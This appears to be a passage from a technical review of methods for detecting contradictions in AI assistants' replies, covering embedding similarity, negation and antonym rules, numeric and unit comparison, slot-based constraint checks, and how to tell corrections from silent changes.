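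The full set has 10 originals for each of two tasks, which makes 80 pairs. One task is to judge whether two hypotheses are really different, and the other is to judge whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Frias ran nine configurations of seven embedding models on the pairs and reported AUROC, which here is the chance that a random pair with the same meaning scores higher than a random pair with opposite meanings. Guessing gives 0.5.

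To imitate an ordinary test set, Frias first compared only reversals worded much like the original statement with restatements worded very differently. Across nine configurations and two tasks, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 results, meaning that every reversal had a higher similarity score than every restatement, and it was at most 0.04 in the rest. When Frias rebalanced the test set by using all four variants and comparing pairs with similar word overlap, AUROC for the same configurations ranged from 0.440 to 0.815.

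The embeddings follow wording closely, separating close from distant wording with an AUROC of at least 0.975 in every configuration. But the better ones also contain information about meaning. On the comparison that matters most for contradiction, a reversal against a paraphrase with the same high overlap, the two strongest configurations reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Frias was also misled by the unbalanced comparison. In an early result, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 cases, and Frias briefly treated this as a main finding. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

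### Why a fixed threshold fails

Frias also tested a check, already in use in a system of AI agents, that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. It caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.9608.

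The lowest score among the 56 harmful edits was 0.832, too high to set off the alarm. None of 15 faithful rewrites set it off either. Alone, the 0 out of 56 shows only that the threshold was far too low. But raising it would hardly have helped. Even when Frias used the test answers to pick the best threshold, balanced accuracy was at most 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful rewrites accepted and the share of harmful edits caught.

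Similarity did worse on changed quantities and units than on negation. AUROC was about 0.44, close to guessing, for edits that inserted or removed a negation. For changed quantities and units it was 0.160 on one set of edits and 0.067 on another, so a changed quantity nearly always scored higher than a faithful rewrite. AUROC was about as poor for edits that replaced "must" with "should". This suggests that a contradiction detector using similarity would miss value substitutions, such as 40 and 55 minutes, even more easily than an added "not".

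No single threshold worked well even for the strong models, because the right threshold depends on how similar the wording is. Suppose close-worded pairs score 0.97 when they agree and 0.92 when they conflict, while distant-worded pairs score 0.75 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.95 sorts the close-worded pairs correctly but rejects the distant-worded pairs that agree, and lowering it to 0.70 sorts the distant-worded pairs correctly but accepts the close-worded pairs that conflict. In Frias's data, the best thresholds for the two groups differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Frias also tested five thresholds from existing software or vendors' advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, on every configuration and task. The median balanced accuracy was 0.525 and the best was 0.700.

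LangChain, a popular software framework for building AI applications, has a filter that drops a document as redundant if its embedding similarity to another document is above 0.95. When one document disagreed with another, the filter dropped it between 20% and 90% of the time, depending on the embedding model. MemClaw's duplicate filter has the same risk.

Frias tried two obvious repairs, fixing every setting on the balanced set before testing them on two other sets of edits. The first switched to one of the strongest embedding models and did no better than chance on either set. The second, which Frias had predicted would pass, gave the program the word overlap along with the similarity score so that it could adjust for wording. It scored 0.750 on the project's own edits, but only 0.533 on edits written in a separate session without access to the project's code or examples.

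It probably failed on the separate set because the link between wording and meaning was different there. In the project's own edits, faithful rewrites shared between 11% and 50% of their words with the original. In the separate set, the range was 6% to 79%, so high overlap was no longer a good sign of a harmful edit. The AUROC of a classifier that reads both texts together fell by a similar amount, from 0.831 to 0.533. A developer who had tested only on home-made examples would have thought both methods worked.

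The study is small. Each combination of meaning and wording has only 10 pairs per task, one annotator labelled them, and Frias examined one deployed system from end to end. The best result, an AUROC of 0.90, has a 95% interval of 0.73 to 1.00. One language model wrote the texts, mostly short software and clinical instructions, and the separate writing session was an isolated run rather than another person's work. The figures may differ for chat replies. The failure of the deployed check is still hard to dismiss because its threshold was far below every score.

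### Changed numbers

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) changed a single figure in passages written like US government guidance on taxes and benefits. Over 174 such pairs, the average similarity between the original and changed passages was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. The size of the change made no visible difference; with the first model, changes of less than 1% and changes of more than 100% both averaged 0.9989. Similarity would probably drop more for short answers about a ferry, because a single figure is a larger part of a short text, but the result is still a reason to avoid embedding whole replies.

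Embedding similarity is also unreliable for short phrases. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, embedded bare measurements such as "5 meters" with 24 models. In the two models they discuss most closely, 2.5 metres was more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because the first two share the characters ".5". On average, the models correctly identified which of two measurements was closer to a third 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best model reached 75%, and larger and newer models were not clearly better. The cosine formula was not the main cause of the errors, since training a simple model to reweight the embedding improved results only slightly.

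*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20% and 5%, and a model was right if it placed the correct answer closer to the question. Average accuracy was 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Models built on LLMs averaged 56% and older types 51%. Accuracy also varied with the format of the number, and was 62% for numbers like 0.8 but no better than chance for four-digit integers.

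To compare two quantities, a contradiction detector only needs to determine whether they are equal, not which is larger. It should treat 40 minutes and 55 minutes as different, and 40 minutes and two-thirds of an hour as the same. Embeddings are unreliable for both. Opitz and Michail found that the embedding models they tested often failed to place equal quantities in different units close together, and that many barely linked a number in digits to the same number in words. Once an extractor has isolated the durations, a few lines of code can convert the units and compare the values exactly.

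### Teaching embeddings about negation

Developers can train an embedding model to separate a sentence from its negation. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences. They trained an existing model, MPNet, to keep each sentence close to its hedged versions and far from its negated ones. This suits contradiction detection, because "Booking early may lower the fare" should stay close to "Booking early lowers the fare". After training, the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39.

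In one test, a model must match two opposite queries to two documents that differ by a negation. The original model ranked 8% of pairs correctly, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The improved model ranked 41% correctly, still less than half, and its score on standard retrieval tests was lower than the original's, at 35.8 compared with 43.1.

Cao's method leaves the model unchanged and reweights the positions in the embedding. Take a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation. Each position contributes a small amount to the similarity with the paraphrase and another to the similarity with the negation. If v is the average difference between the two contributions at position k, after rescaling, the weight of that position is:

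wₖ = exp(a × vₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a × vᵢ)

Embedding positions that help tell paraphrases from negations get more weight, by an amount that the setting a controls. On simple negations, the average accuracy of eight models at picking out the paraphrase rose from 77% to 82%. On a harder test that combined negations with opposites such as "good" and "bad", 200 training examples were enough to raise it from 59% to 74%. A program can search with the original embeddings and apply the weights only when it compares two statements, so the search doesn't get worse.

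In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four embedding models to push apart sentences that differ by a negation, a spatial relation or a swap of roles, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The training clearly lowered the similarity between sentences that differed by a negation or spatial relation, but the improvement for swapped roles was less certain. Search quality fell by 8 to 9% in three small models and by 40% in a larger one.

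Ralev and colleagues recommend ordinary cosine similarity for the search and a separate check for the decision. Their check compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other, producing a grid of similarities. Taking the best match for each word doesn't work, because sentences like "The Aurora tows the Borealis" and "The Borealis tows the Aurora" contain the same words, so each word has a near-perfect match. A small neural network that uses the pattern of the whole grid was much better at rejecting such pairs, but it is a trained classifier rather than a similarity threshold.

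### Teaching embeddings to find contradictions

Xu and colleagues' SparseCL was an early attempt to retrieve contradictions directly. The idea is that a paraphrase changes many positions in the embedding a little, while a contradiction changes a few positions a lot. Xu and colleagues trained a second embedding model to behave this way. To measure how concentrated the difference x between two embeddings of D numbers is, they used Hoyer sparsity:

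H(x) = (√D − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√D − 1)

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the Euclidean length. With four numbers, a difference of (2, 0, 0, 0) gives H = (2 − 2/2) / (2 − 1) = 1, the maximum, and a difference of (1, 1, 1, 1) gives H = (2 − 4/2) / (2 − 1) = 0. The program adds a weighted H to the cosine similarity, so a passage ranks high if it is on the same topic and its embedding differs mainly in a few coordinates.

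In 2024, SparseCL raised a standard ranking score with a maximum of 1 from about 0.60 to 0.91 and 0.97 on two collections of passages that GPT-4 had rewritten as paraphrases and contradictions. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) found in *MOLDCAST* that part of this gain didn't depend on comparing two texts. They replaced the embedding of each query from SparseCL's second model with the average over all queries, so this part of the score could depend only on the stored passage. SparseCL still kept 28% of its gain on one collection and 63% on the other. GPT-4's contradictions have a recognizable style, including more denials, and a model can learn to rank that style higher regardless of the query.

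Banerjee and Usbeck built a test from real Wikipedia edits, of which 61% changed a number and only 1% added or removed a negation. Each query paraphrases one version of a sentence, and the program should rank the other version higher. Every sentence is the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to another, so a program that just prefers a certain style can't get both right. Ordinary cosine similarity ranked the contradiction higher for 1.2% of queries, and SparseCL did so for 12.1%.

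Their own method, MOLDCAST, reached 39.9%. It describes each text by a set of slots. Each slot has a value v, and a commitment a between 0 and 1 for how far the text fills that slot. The conflict between a query q and a passage d, over n slots, is:

K(q, d) = (1/n) × Σ a_q × a_d × ‖v_q − v_d‖²

A slot adds to the score only if both texts fill it, and it adds more the further apart their values are. This resembles comparing triples. In practice, though, the slots didn't end up representing separate facts. Every text filled every slot, and the slots behaved like copies of one another.

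The embeddings mainly recorded the form of the numbers in a sentence, not their size. The conflict between 6 and 7 was as large as that between 6 and 90, so the model would treat a correction from 40 to 41 minutes much like a jump from 40 to 400. MOLDCAST did three times as well as SparseCL, but it still chose the agreeing sentence over the contradicting one for 60% of queries, which is worse than choosing at random.

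Both methods are designed to search large collections quickly, where processing every pair of texts together would take too long. Xu and colleagues found that a model that processes both texts together is at least 200 times slower than comparing embeddings. A single conversation rarely contains more than a few hundred facts, so a detector can use embeddings to find the likely pairs and still have time for a slower comparison of each one.

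## Rules for negation, reversed relations and changed values

Once a program finds an earlier fact about the same thing as a new one, it has to decide whether the two facts conflict. SKG-Eval does this with a cascade, a list of checks that it runs in a fixed order on each pair of facts. The first check whose conditions hold determines the result. Some checks flag a conflict and attach a confidence between 0 and 1. Others abstain, and the program drops the pair without flagging it. Shil and Samui put the checks they consider most reliable first, so an explicit "not" takes priority over a vaguer difference in meaning.

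### The cascade and its score

Most of the checks use two cosine similarities. Relation similarity compares the two relations, such as "takes" and "lasts", and object similarity compares the two objects, such as "40 minutes" and "55 minutes". Before the cascade starts, a separate filter removes earlier facts that the user has asked to change. Every other pair goes through nine checks:

| Order | Check | Conditions | Confidence |
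|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negation flip | Exactly one relation contains a negation marker; object similarity above 0.40; neither relation has the label elaboration, solution or diagnosis | 0.95 |
| 2 | Antonym | The relations are opposites on a list; object similarity above 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Intent guard | The facts have different intents, such as statement and hypothesis | Abstains |
| 4 | Elaboration guard | The new relation has the label elaboration, solution or diagnosis | Abstains |
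| 5 | Noise floor | Relation similarity below 0.15 or object similarity below 0.10 | Abstains |
| 6 | Numeric mismatch | Relation similarity above 0.70; the objects contain different numbers | 0.92 |
| 7 | Exclusive-object conflict | Relation similarity above 0.85; object similarity below 0.35; both facts exclusive | 1 − object similarity |
| 8 | Same-type conflict | Relation similarity above 0.85; object similarity below 0.85; objects of the same type; both facts exclusive | 1 − object similarity, but at least 0.60 |
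| 9 | Residual drift | Relation similarity above 0.60; object similarity between 0.10 and 0.75 | 1 − object similarity if that similarity is below 0.40, otherwise 0.45 |

The negation markers are "not", "never", "no", "does not", "cannot" and "without". The list of opposites includes increase/decrease, cause/prevent, allow/prevent, accept/reject and always/never.

From the confidences, the program calculates a logic score for the turn:

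logic = 1 − highest confidence

If no check flags a conflict, the score is 1. Only the highest confidence counts, so a reply that denies three earlier facts scores no lower than a reply that denies one.

The program then combines the logic score with a score for how well the reply answers the user (relevance) and one for how well it connects to the earlier conversation (consistency). Short replies and short questions have their own weights. In all other cases the formula is:

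quality = 0.50 × relevance + 0.20 × consistency + 0.30 × logic

Logic makes up less than a third of this total, so a relevant reply could contradict an earlier one and still score well. To prevent this, the program caps a turn's quality at 0.40 if its logic score is below 0.60. A turn needs a quality of 0.60 to pass, so a capped turn fails.

### The three ferry conflicts

The table shows the result for each ferry conflict, assuming that every later reply has a relevance of 0.80 and a consistency of 1.00.

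| Later statement | Check | Confidence | Logic | Quality before the gate | Quality after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs are not allowed on board | Negation flip | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.615 | 0.40 |
| Booking early raises the fare | Antonym | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.636 | 0.40 |
| The crossing takes 55 minutes | Numeric mismatch | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.624 | 0.40 |

In the dog example, the relations are "are allowed" and "are not allowed", and only the second contains a negation marker. Both objects are "on board", so their similarity is 1, which is above 0.40.

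The two statements about the fare contain no marker. They have the same object, and the antonym check flags them if "lowers" and "raises" are on its list.

The crossing times get further down the cascade. Both are plain statements with no marker and no opposites, so they pass the guards. Their relations are identical, their values differ (40 and 55), and their object similarity only has to reach 0.10, which two durations will almost certainly do.

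All three turns would have passed without the gate. In a similar example from Shil and Samui, an assistant first says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and later says that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The word "no" triggers the negation check, and the gate lowers the turn's quality from 0.615 to 0.40.

### Every conflict triggers the gate

Residual drift is supposed to be the mildest check, for pairs that diverge in meaning without an explicit contradiction. When object similarity is at least 0.40, its confidence is 0.45, which gives a logic score of 0.55. When object similarity is between 0.10 and 0.40, the confidence is 1 minus the similarity, so the logic score equals the similarity. Both scores are below 0.60, so residual drift always triggers the gate.

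Any conflict with a confidence above 0.40 triggers the gate. All the other conflict checks have a confidence of at least 0.60, so they trigger it too. The program therefore fails a turn for a slight divergence in meaning as well as for a flat denial.

One of Shil and Samui's examples conflicts with this rule. In the third turn of a conversation about nutrition, the assistant says that carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source. Shil and Samui report a logic score of 0.55 from residual drift, call this a mild penalty and describe the turn as passing. With their scores of 0.82 for relevance and 0.65 for consistency, the weighted sum is 0.705, which would pass, but the gate should have lowered it to 0.40.

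The example also breaks a second rule. "Carbohydrates" and "fuel source" are both new in that turn, so no earlier fact shares a node with them. With nothing to compare, the program should have given a logic score of 1. The example may come from an earlier version of the rules, or Shil and Samui may have written it by hand.

Lowering the gate's threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 would better fit the description of a mild penalty. Drift with a confidence of 0.45 would then lower the turn's score by a few points without failing the turn, while every stronger conflict would still trigger the gate.

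### What the negation check compares

The negation check compares the objects but not the relations. Suppose an assistant says "Travelling in August increases the fare" and later "Travelling in August does not decrease the fare". The statements agree, but only one contains "not" and the objects are identical, so the program flags them as a contradiction with a confidence of 0.95. "The ferry carries bicycles" and "The ferry does not charge for bicycles" also meet all the conditions, although one is about carrying and the other about charging.

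A better check would remove the negation marker and compare what remains. If the remaining relations mean the same thing, as with "allowed" and "not allowed", the statements conflict. If they are opposites, as with "increases" and "does not decrease", the statements are compatible. Opposites often have similar embeddings, so the check would also need the list of opposites to distinguish these cases reliably.

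The published rules, read literally, don't compare subjects either. The program compares any two facts that share a node, even if that node is the object of both. "Dogs are allowed on board" and "Smoking is not allowed on board" share the node "on board", and only the second contains a marker, so the program would flag them. Requiring the subjects to match would prevent this error and lose few correct detections, since none of the nine checks is designed for facts with different subjects.

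Another weakness is that the negation check runs before the intent guard, which should stop the program from comparing a hypothesis with a plain statement. If the assistant writes "In a storm, dogs would not be allowed on board", the program can flag a conflict with the earlier statement before it reaches the guard.

The check also misses denials without a listed marker. "Dogs are banned on board" has no marker, and "Dogs aren't allowed on board" has one only if the extractor expands "aren't" to "are not". If the extractor turns "The ferry carries no dogs" into (ferry, carries, no dogs), the marker is in the object, which the check doesn't search. Shil and Samui's extractor already labels each relation as an assertion or a denial. The negation check could use that label instead of searching for "not", although it would then depend more on the language model.

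### NegEx and the reach of a "not"

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades because patient records often mention a disease only to rule it out. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, a program that detects whether a sentence denies a symptom or disease. NegEx doesn't compare two statements, but a negation check depends on correctly identifying what each statement denies.

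NegEx takes a sentence in which another program has marked the medical terms and searches it for phrases from a list of 35. Some of these, such as "not certain whether" and "gram negative", only look like negations, and NegEx ignores them. Others, such as "no evidence of", negate a term that follows them, and some, such as "unlikely", negate a term that comes before them. Up to five words may stand between the phrase and the term, a limit set because a negation usually covers only part of a sentence. For example, "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia" negates the infiltrates but not the tachycardia.

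Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences containing 1,235 medical terms, with physicians' judgements as the reference. They compared it with an older program that treated every term after any of six phrases as negated, up to the end of the sentence. NegEx had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 77.8%, while the older program had a precision of 68.4% and a recall of 88.3%. The five-word limit removed many false negations, but it meant that NegEx could miss the last few items in a list of eight negated symptoms.

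Three phrases ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") accounted for 82% of the negations that NegEx correctly found. But when NegEx relied on "not", it was right only 58% of the time. "We did not detect an infection" denies the infection, while "We did not treat the infection" implies that there was one. Chapman and colleagues concluded that working out what "not" applies to would need further research.

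SKG-Eval relies on its extractor to put "not" in the right triple. Even then, a negation marker in the relation doesn't always make the statement a denial. If the assistant says "The operator renewed its licence" and later "The operator did not forget to renew its licence", the statements agree, but the program can flag them because one relation contains "not" and both objects are "licence". A list of phrases that only look like negations, like the one in NegEx, would help with such cases and with "not only" and "no later than", but SKG-Eval's published rules don't include one.

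Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, extended NegEx to recognize whether a condition is in the past, hypothetical or about someone other than the patient. A contradiction detector needs much the same information, since two statements conflict only if they concern the same thing at the same time. ConText also replaced the five-word limit. A phrase like "no signs of" instead applies up to the end of the sentence unless a listed word ends its reach earlier, according to *ContextD*, an adaptation for Dutch medical records. If "but" is on that list, the "no" in "No dogs or cats, but bicycles are welcome" applies to the dogs and cats but not to the bicycles.

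Trained models now detect negation very accurately. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on radiology reports. Small models trained on 4,200 reports labelled by people reached an F1 of 0.982 to 0.985, and GPT-5.3 Chat reached 0.974 when given ten examples. The task also covered some speculative wording, so these results aren't directly comparable with those for NegEx.

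Hand-written rules are still in use. *MultiCaRe-Thorax* (Abu Jassar, Almalkawi et al., 2026) labelled chest X-rays by searching the accompanying reports for disease names, patterns and negations. The labels agreed with a manual review of 500 reports 95% of the time, though this figure covers the whole procedure, not just negation. Medical reports suit such rules because they repeat a small set of phrases. Chat replies vary more, so the same rules would probably do worse on them.

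### Lists of opposites

The antonym check can only find opposites that are on its list. Shil and Samui's published examples don't include "raises" and "lowers", although the full list may. If the pair is missing, no later check would catch the contradiction. The statements contain no numbers to compare, and the last three checks require an object similarity below 0.85, but both objects here are "fare", so their similarity is 1. The program would then give the turn a logic score of 1, meaning it found no contradiction. Shil and Samui acknowledge that a limited list can lower recall in specialized fields.

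Adding pairs raises recall but can also cause more false alarms, because the objects need a similarity of only 0.10. For example, "Booking early lowers the fare" and "Booking early raises your chance of getting a cabin" are both good reasons to book early. But their subjects match and their relations are opposites, so the program will flag them if their objects reach that threshold. It will also flag "Booking early lowers the fare" and "Fuel costs raise the fare", which share the node "fare".

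Both errors would be rarer if the check required the same subject and a much higher object similarity, perhaps 0.80. But it would then miss some conflicts in which the assistant uses different words for the same object, such as "fare" and "what you pay".

Negated opposites need separate treatment. "Booking early does not lower the fare" and "Booking early does not raise the fare" are compatible, because the fare may stay the same. The negation check skips this pair because both statements contain "not". But if the antonym check only looks for listed words inside each relation, it will find "lower" and "raise" and wrongly flag a conflict.

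### Units, dates and ranges

The numeric check extracts the numbers from the two objects and tests whether they differ. This works for 40 and 55 minutes, but numbers often need more interpretation:

| Earlier object | Later object | Do they conflict? | Comparison of the numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 0.67 hours | No, after rounding | Conflict, because 40 ≠ 0.67 |
| 40 minutes | 40 hours | Yes | No conflict, because 40 = 40 |
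| 14:00 | 2 pm | No | Conflict |
| 3 May 2026 | 2026-05-03 | No | Depends on how the program splits the dates |
| 40 to 55 minutes | 45 minutes | No | Depends on which numbers it compares |

A program can store each quantity as a value and a unit, then convert both quantities to the same unit before comparing them. The comparison also has to allow for rounding. If a model gives a duration as 40 minutes in one statement and 0.67 hours in another, a test for exact equality would fail, because 0.67 hours is 40.2 minutes. But 0.67 could be rounded from anything between 0.665 and 0.675 hours, which is 39.9 to 40.5 minutes, so the two statements are consistent.

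Intervals also work for ranges. "40 to 55 minutes" becomes [40, 55], "45 minutes" becomes [45, 45], and the program flags a conflict only if the intervals don't overlap. "At least 40 minutes" has no upper limit. The developer has to choose a margin for "about 40 minutes". Dates and times need a standard format, and some remain ambiguous. For example, 05/06 is 5 June in Britain and 6 May in the United States.

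Numbers written as words cause a different error. If the assistant says "40 minutes" and later "two-thirds of an hour", the second object contains no digits, so the numeric check probably doesn't apply and the pair moves on to the same-type check. Both facts are exclusive and both objects are durations, so the program flags a conflict if their similarity is below 0.85. A similarity that low is quite likely, since Opitz and Michail found that many embedding models barely link a number in digits to the same number in words.

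The numeric check also compares numbers that count different things. "The ferry has 3 bars" and "The ferry has 120 cabins" have the same relation and different numbers, so the program flags them with a confidence of 0.92 unless the objects have almost nothing in common. It also flags "The ferry leaves at 9:00" and "The ferry leaves at 14:00", even if the ferry makes both trips. A program could avoid the first error by comparing only numbers that count the same thing, and the second by flagging a pair only if both facts are exclusive.

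The threshold for relations can hide real conflicts. If the assistant says that the crossing "takes" 40 minutes and later that it "lasts" 55, the numeric check applies only when the similarity between the two verbs is above 0.70. Mapping both verbs to a single "duration" relation would remove this dependence on the embedding model.

### Different objects and the missing guard

The exclusive-object and same-type checks are meant to find two objects where only one can be correct, such as two birthplaces. Both treat objects with different embeddings as different things, which can produce false contradictions. In an example from Ritter and colleagues, Mozart was born in Salzburg and also in Austria. If the two names have a similarity of 0.60 and the extractor gives them the same type, the same-type check flags the pair with a confidence of 0.60. If the extractor gives them different types, residual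 drift flags it with a confidence of 0.45. Either way the turn fails, although both statements are true. A list of places and the regions that contain them would prevent this error, but the program would need similar lists for other kinds of objects.

The confidence of the exclusive-object check rises as the objects become less alike, until their similarity falls below the noise floor and the program abstains. For example, the confidence is 0.89 at a similarity of 0.11, but the program abstains at 0.09. The check could therefore miss a contradiction between two birthplaces with nothing in common, even though it was designed for such cases.

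Additive facts, which allow several objects, are harder to assess because Shil and Samui don't define when their "exclusivity guard" applies. They name it in the text along with the three other guards, but leave it out of their table of checks and the ordered list in the appendix.

Without such a guard, the program penalizes an assistant for adding information. Suppose the assistant says "The ferry carries cars" and later "The ferry carries bicycles". The two checks for exclusive facts skip the pair, but the residual drift check doesn't consider whether a fact is labeled exclusive. The relations are identical, so if "cars" and "bicycles" have a similarity of 0.50, the program flags the pair with a confidence of 0.45. The gate then lowers the score of a correct and useful reply to 0.40.

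The missing guard might run before the numeric check and drop every pair that contains an additive fact. This would prevent false contradictions about the ferry's cars and bicycles and about its bars and cabins, but the program would miss real numeric conflicts whenever the extractor mistakenly labelled a fact additive. If the guard runs after the numeric check, it prevents only the false contradiction about cars and bicycles. If it applies only to the exclusive-object and same-type checks, it has no effect, because both already require exclusive facts.

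One of Shil and Samui's test conversations suggests that residual drift applies to additive facts. A speaker says "I wash dirty dishes" and later "I sweep the kitchen floor", and Shil and Samui expect strong drift. But one person can do both chores, so the statements don't contradict each other. In another test, the speaker's favourite colour changes from blue to green. Shil and Samui expect residual drift here too, though elsewhere they list favourite colour as a fact with only one correct value. If the extractor labels both statements exclusive, the exclusive-object or same-type check will probably flag them first.

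### Swapped roles

None of the nine checks tests for swapped roles. "Ann manages Bob" and "Bob manages Ann" contain no marker, opposites or numbers. "Manages" is additive, since Ann can manage several people, so the checks for exclusive facts don't apply. Only the residual drift check remains, and it compares the objects "Bob" and "Ann". The program flags the pair if their similarity is between 0.10 and 0.75 and misses it if the similarity is higher. The result depends on how similar the names are, not on who manages whom. The program would treat "Ann manages Bob" and "Ann manages Carl" in much the same way, although they are compatible.

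Triples make a swap easy to detect, because the subject of each fact is the object of the other. The program also needs to know that the relation is asymmetric, which means that it can't hold in both directions:

∀x, y: R(x, y) ⇒ ¬R(y, x)

"Manages" and "is older than" are normally asymmetric, so "Bob manages Ann" would contradict "Ann manages Bob". "Is married to" is symmetric, so swapping the names doesn't change the meaning. "Phoned" is neither, because if Ann phoned Bob, Bob may or may not have phoned Ann. A developer could keep a list of asymmetric relations and flag a swap only for those.

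Passive sentences need to be converted to active ones before comparison. The extractor may turn "Bob is managed by Ann" into (Bob, is managed by, Ann), which agrees with (Ann, manages, Bob). A program that treats "is managed by" and "manages" as the same relation would wrongly detect a swap between Ann and Bob.

### Rules for a fixed set of facts

Many of these difficulties disappear when a developer knows in advance which facts a conversation can contain. A booking assistant might store facts in slots, which are named fields with a limited set of values. The ferry slots could be "duration in minutes", "dogs allowed" (yes or no) and "effect of early booking on the fare" (lowers, raises or none). The program can then detect all three ferry conflicts by checking whether the same slot has two different values. It doesn't need to compare embeddings or search for "not", but it ignores everything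 without a slot, such as whether the crossing is rough.

*Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early benchmark for such assistants. The benchmark labels each reply for conflicts with the earlier conversation, the user's latest request and a knowledge base, which is the assistant's table of facts. Conflicts with the conversation include changes of subject, such as giving directions to a market after discussing a petrol station, so the category is wider than contradiction. The best trained model of the time got all three labels right for 51.3% of replies, compared with 93.2% for people. It did worst on conflicts with the earlier conversation, which Qin and colleagues say is because it is hard to work out what later words refer to.

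*Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction* (Labruna and Magnini, 2024) uses explicit rules instead of a trained model. It treats a conversation as a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and rules about which combinations are allowed. Every slot value or count in the conversation becomes a variable. A solver program then finds all the combinations that satisfy the rules, and the conversation is consistent if its own values are among them.

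Three of the six rules concern slot values. A value must fit its slot, so a restaurant can't be "in the expensive". Mentions that refer to the same value must agree, and values listed in one sentence must differ from each other. The other three rules check stated counts against the knowledge base. "There are no such restaurants" requires zero matching entries, "there are many" requires at least one, and "there are three" requires exactly three.

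In Labruna and Magnini's example, the knowledge base lists two Spanish restaurants and one Lebanese. The user asks for Spanish food. The assistant first says there are three Spanish restaurants, which breaks the rule about exact counts, and then recommends the Lebanese one, which breaks the rule that mentions must agree.

The agreement rule comes closest to checking for self-contradiction, but it's hard to apply to a new conversation. As written, it links only mentions with the same slot and value, so it wouldn't link "Spanish" to "Lebanese". In the 2024 experiments, the links apparently came from an original dialogue written by people. The researchers blanked out its values, and a language model filled them in again. A live chat has no original, so the program has to work out which mentions should agree, which is the same problem as matching subjects in triples.

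*Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) tested the rules as a detector on 108 restaurant and travel dialogues. Half were consistent, and the other half contained randomly changed values. With annotated slot values, the solver classified 91.6% of the dialogues correctly. When it checked each turn separately, accuracy fell to 79.0%, because some conflicts span several turns. When GPT-4o extracted the slot values, accuracy was 75.9%, and extraction again caused most of the errors.

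When the solver finds no match, it can search for the valid combination closest to the conversation and suggest the smallest correction. In the restaurant example, it could change "three" to "two" and "Lebanese" to "Spanish". This works because the knowledge base contains the right answer. If two statements about a ferry conflict and there is no timetable to check, a solver could make them agree but couldn't determine which one to change.

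The method would probably score lower than 91.6% in practice. Before splitting the dialogues into two halves, Labruna and colleagues used the solver and manual inspection to find and remove the roughly 10% that were already inconsistent, so they may have removed some of the harder cases. They also chose the random changes to conflict with the knowledge base, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method detects contradictions between two of the assistant's own statements.

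In a second experiment with similar results, language models filled in the blanks in 950 dialogues. The best of them, GPT-4o and o1, satisfied every rule in only 14%. Dropping the rule about exact counts raised the share of consistent dialogues to 21%, while dropping the agreement rule raised it only to 15%. Most of the errors that decided whether a dialogue was consistent were therefore conflicts with the knowledge base rather than conflicts between turns.

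## Telling a contradiction from a correction or an update

If an assistant first says a ferry crossing takes 40 minutes and later says 55, whether it did anything wrong depends on why the figure changed. A rule that compares the two numbers gives the same result whatever the reason.

| Case | What happens | Flag as a contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Requested change | The user asks to take the slower night boat, and the assistant gives 55 minutes | No |
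| Open correction | The assistant writes "I gave you the wrong figure earlier, it takes 55 minutes" | No |
| Changed world | The assistant writes that the winter timetable began today and the crossing now takes 55 minutes | No |
| Silent switch | The user asks again, and the assistant writes "The crossing takes 55 minutes" | Yes |

In the first three cases, the user can tell which figure to rely on and why it differs from the old one. After a silent switch, the user has no reason to prefer either figure and may not notice that they differ. A detector should flag only the silent switch as a contradiction and record the other three as revisions. That record is still useful because an assistant that corrects itself ten times in one conversation is not very reliable, even if it does so openly.

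A revision should also exempt only the facts it concerns. If the assistant corrects the crossing time and, in the same reply, reverses its answer about dogs without comment, the reversal is still a contradiction.

### SKG-Eval's revision filter

Shil and Samui gave SKG-Eval a filter for requested changes, which runs before the cascade of contradiction checks. The program looks in the user's message for a marker such as "change", "replace", "update", "switch" or "instead". If it finds one, it works out which earlier facts the user wants to change and leaves them out of the comparison:

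facts to compare = earlier facts at the node − facts the user asked to change

In one example, a user launching a coffee brand has a slogan about fuelling your day, then asks the assistant to change it to one about relaxing. Without the filter, the program could treat the new slogan as contradicting the old one.

Removing an earlier statement from comparison when the user asks for a change works for a slogan, because the user decides what the slogan is. It can fail for facts, such as how long a ferry takes. If the assistant has said 40 minutes and the user writes "Change that to 55 minutes", the filter can remove the 40 minutes from comparison, and the assistant can then adopt the user's figure without a penalty. The published rules don't separate choices, which a user can change by asking, from facts about the world.

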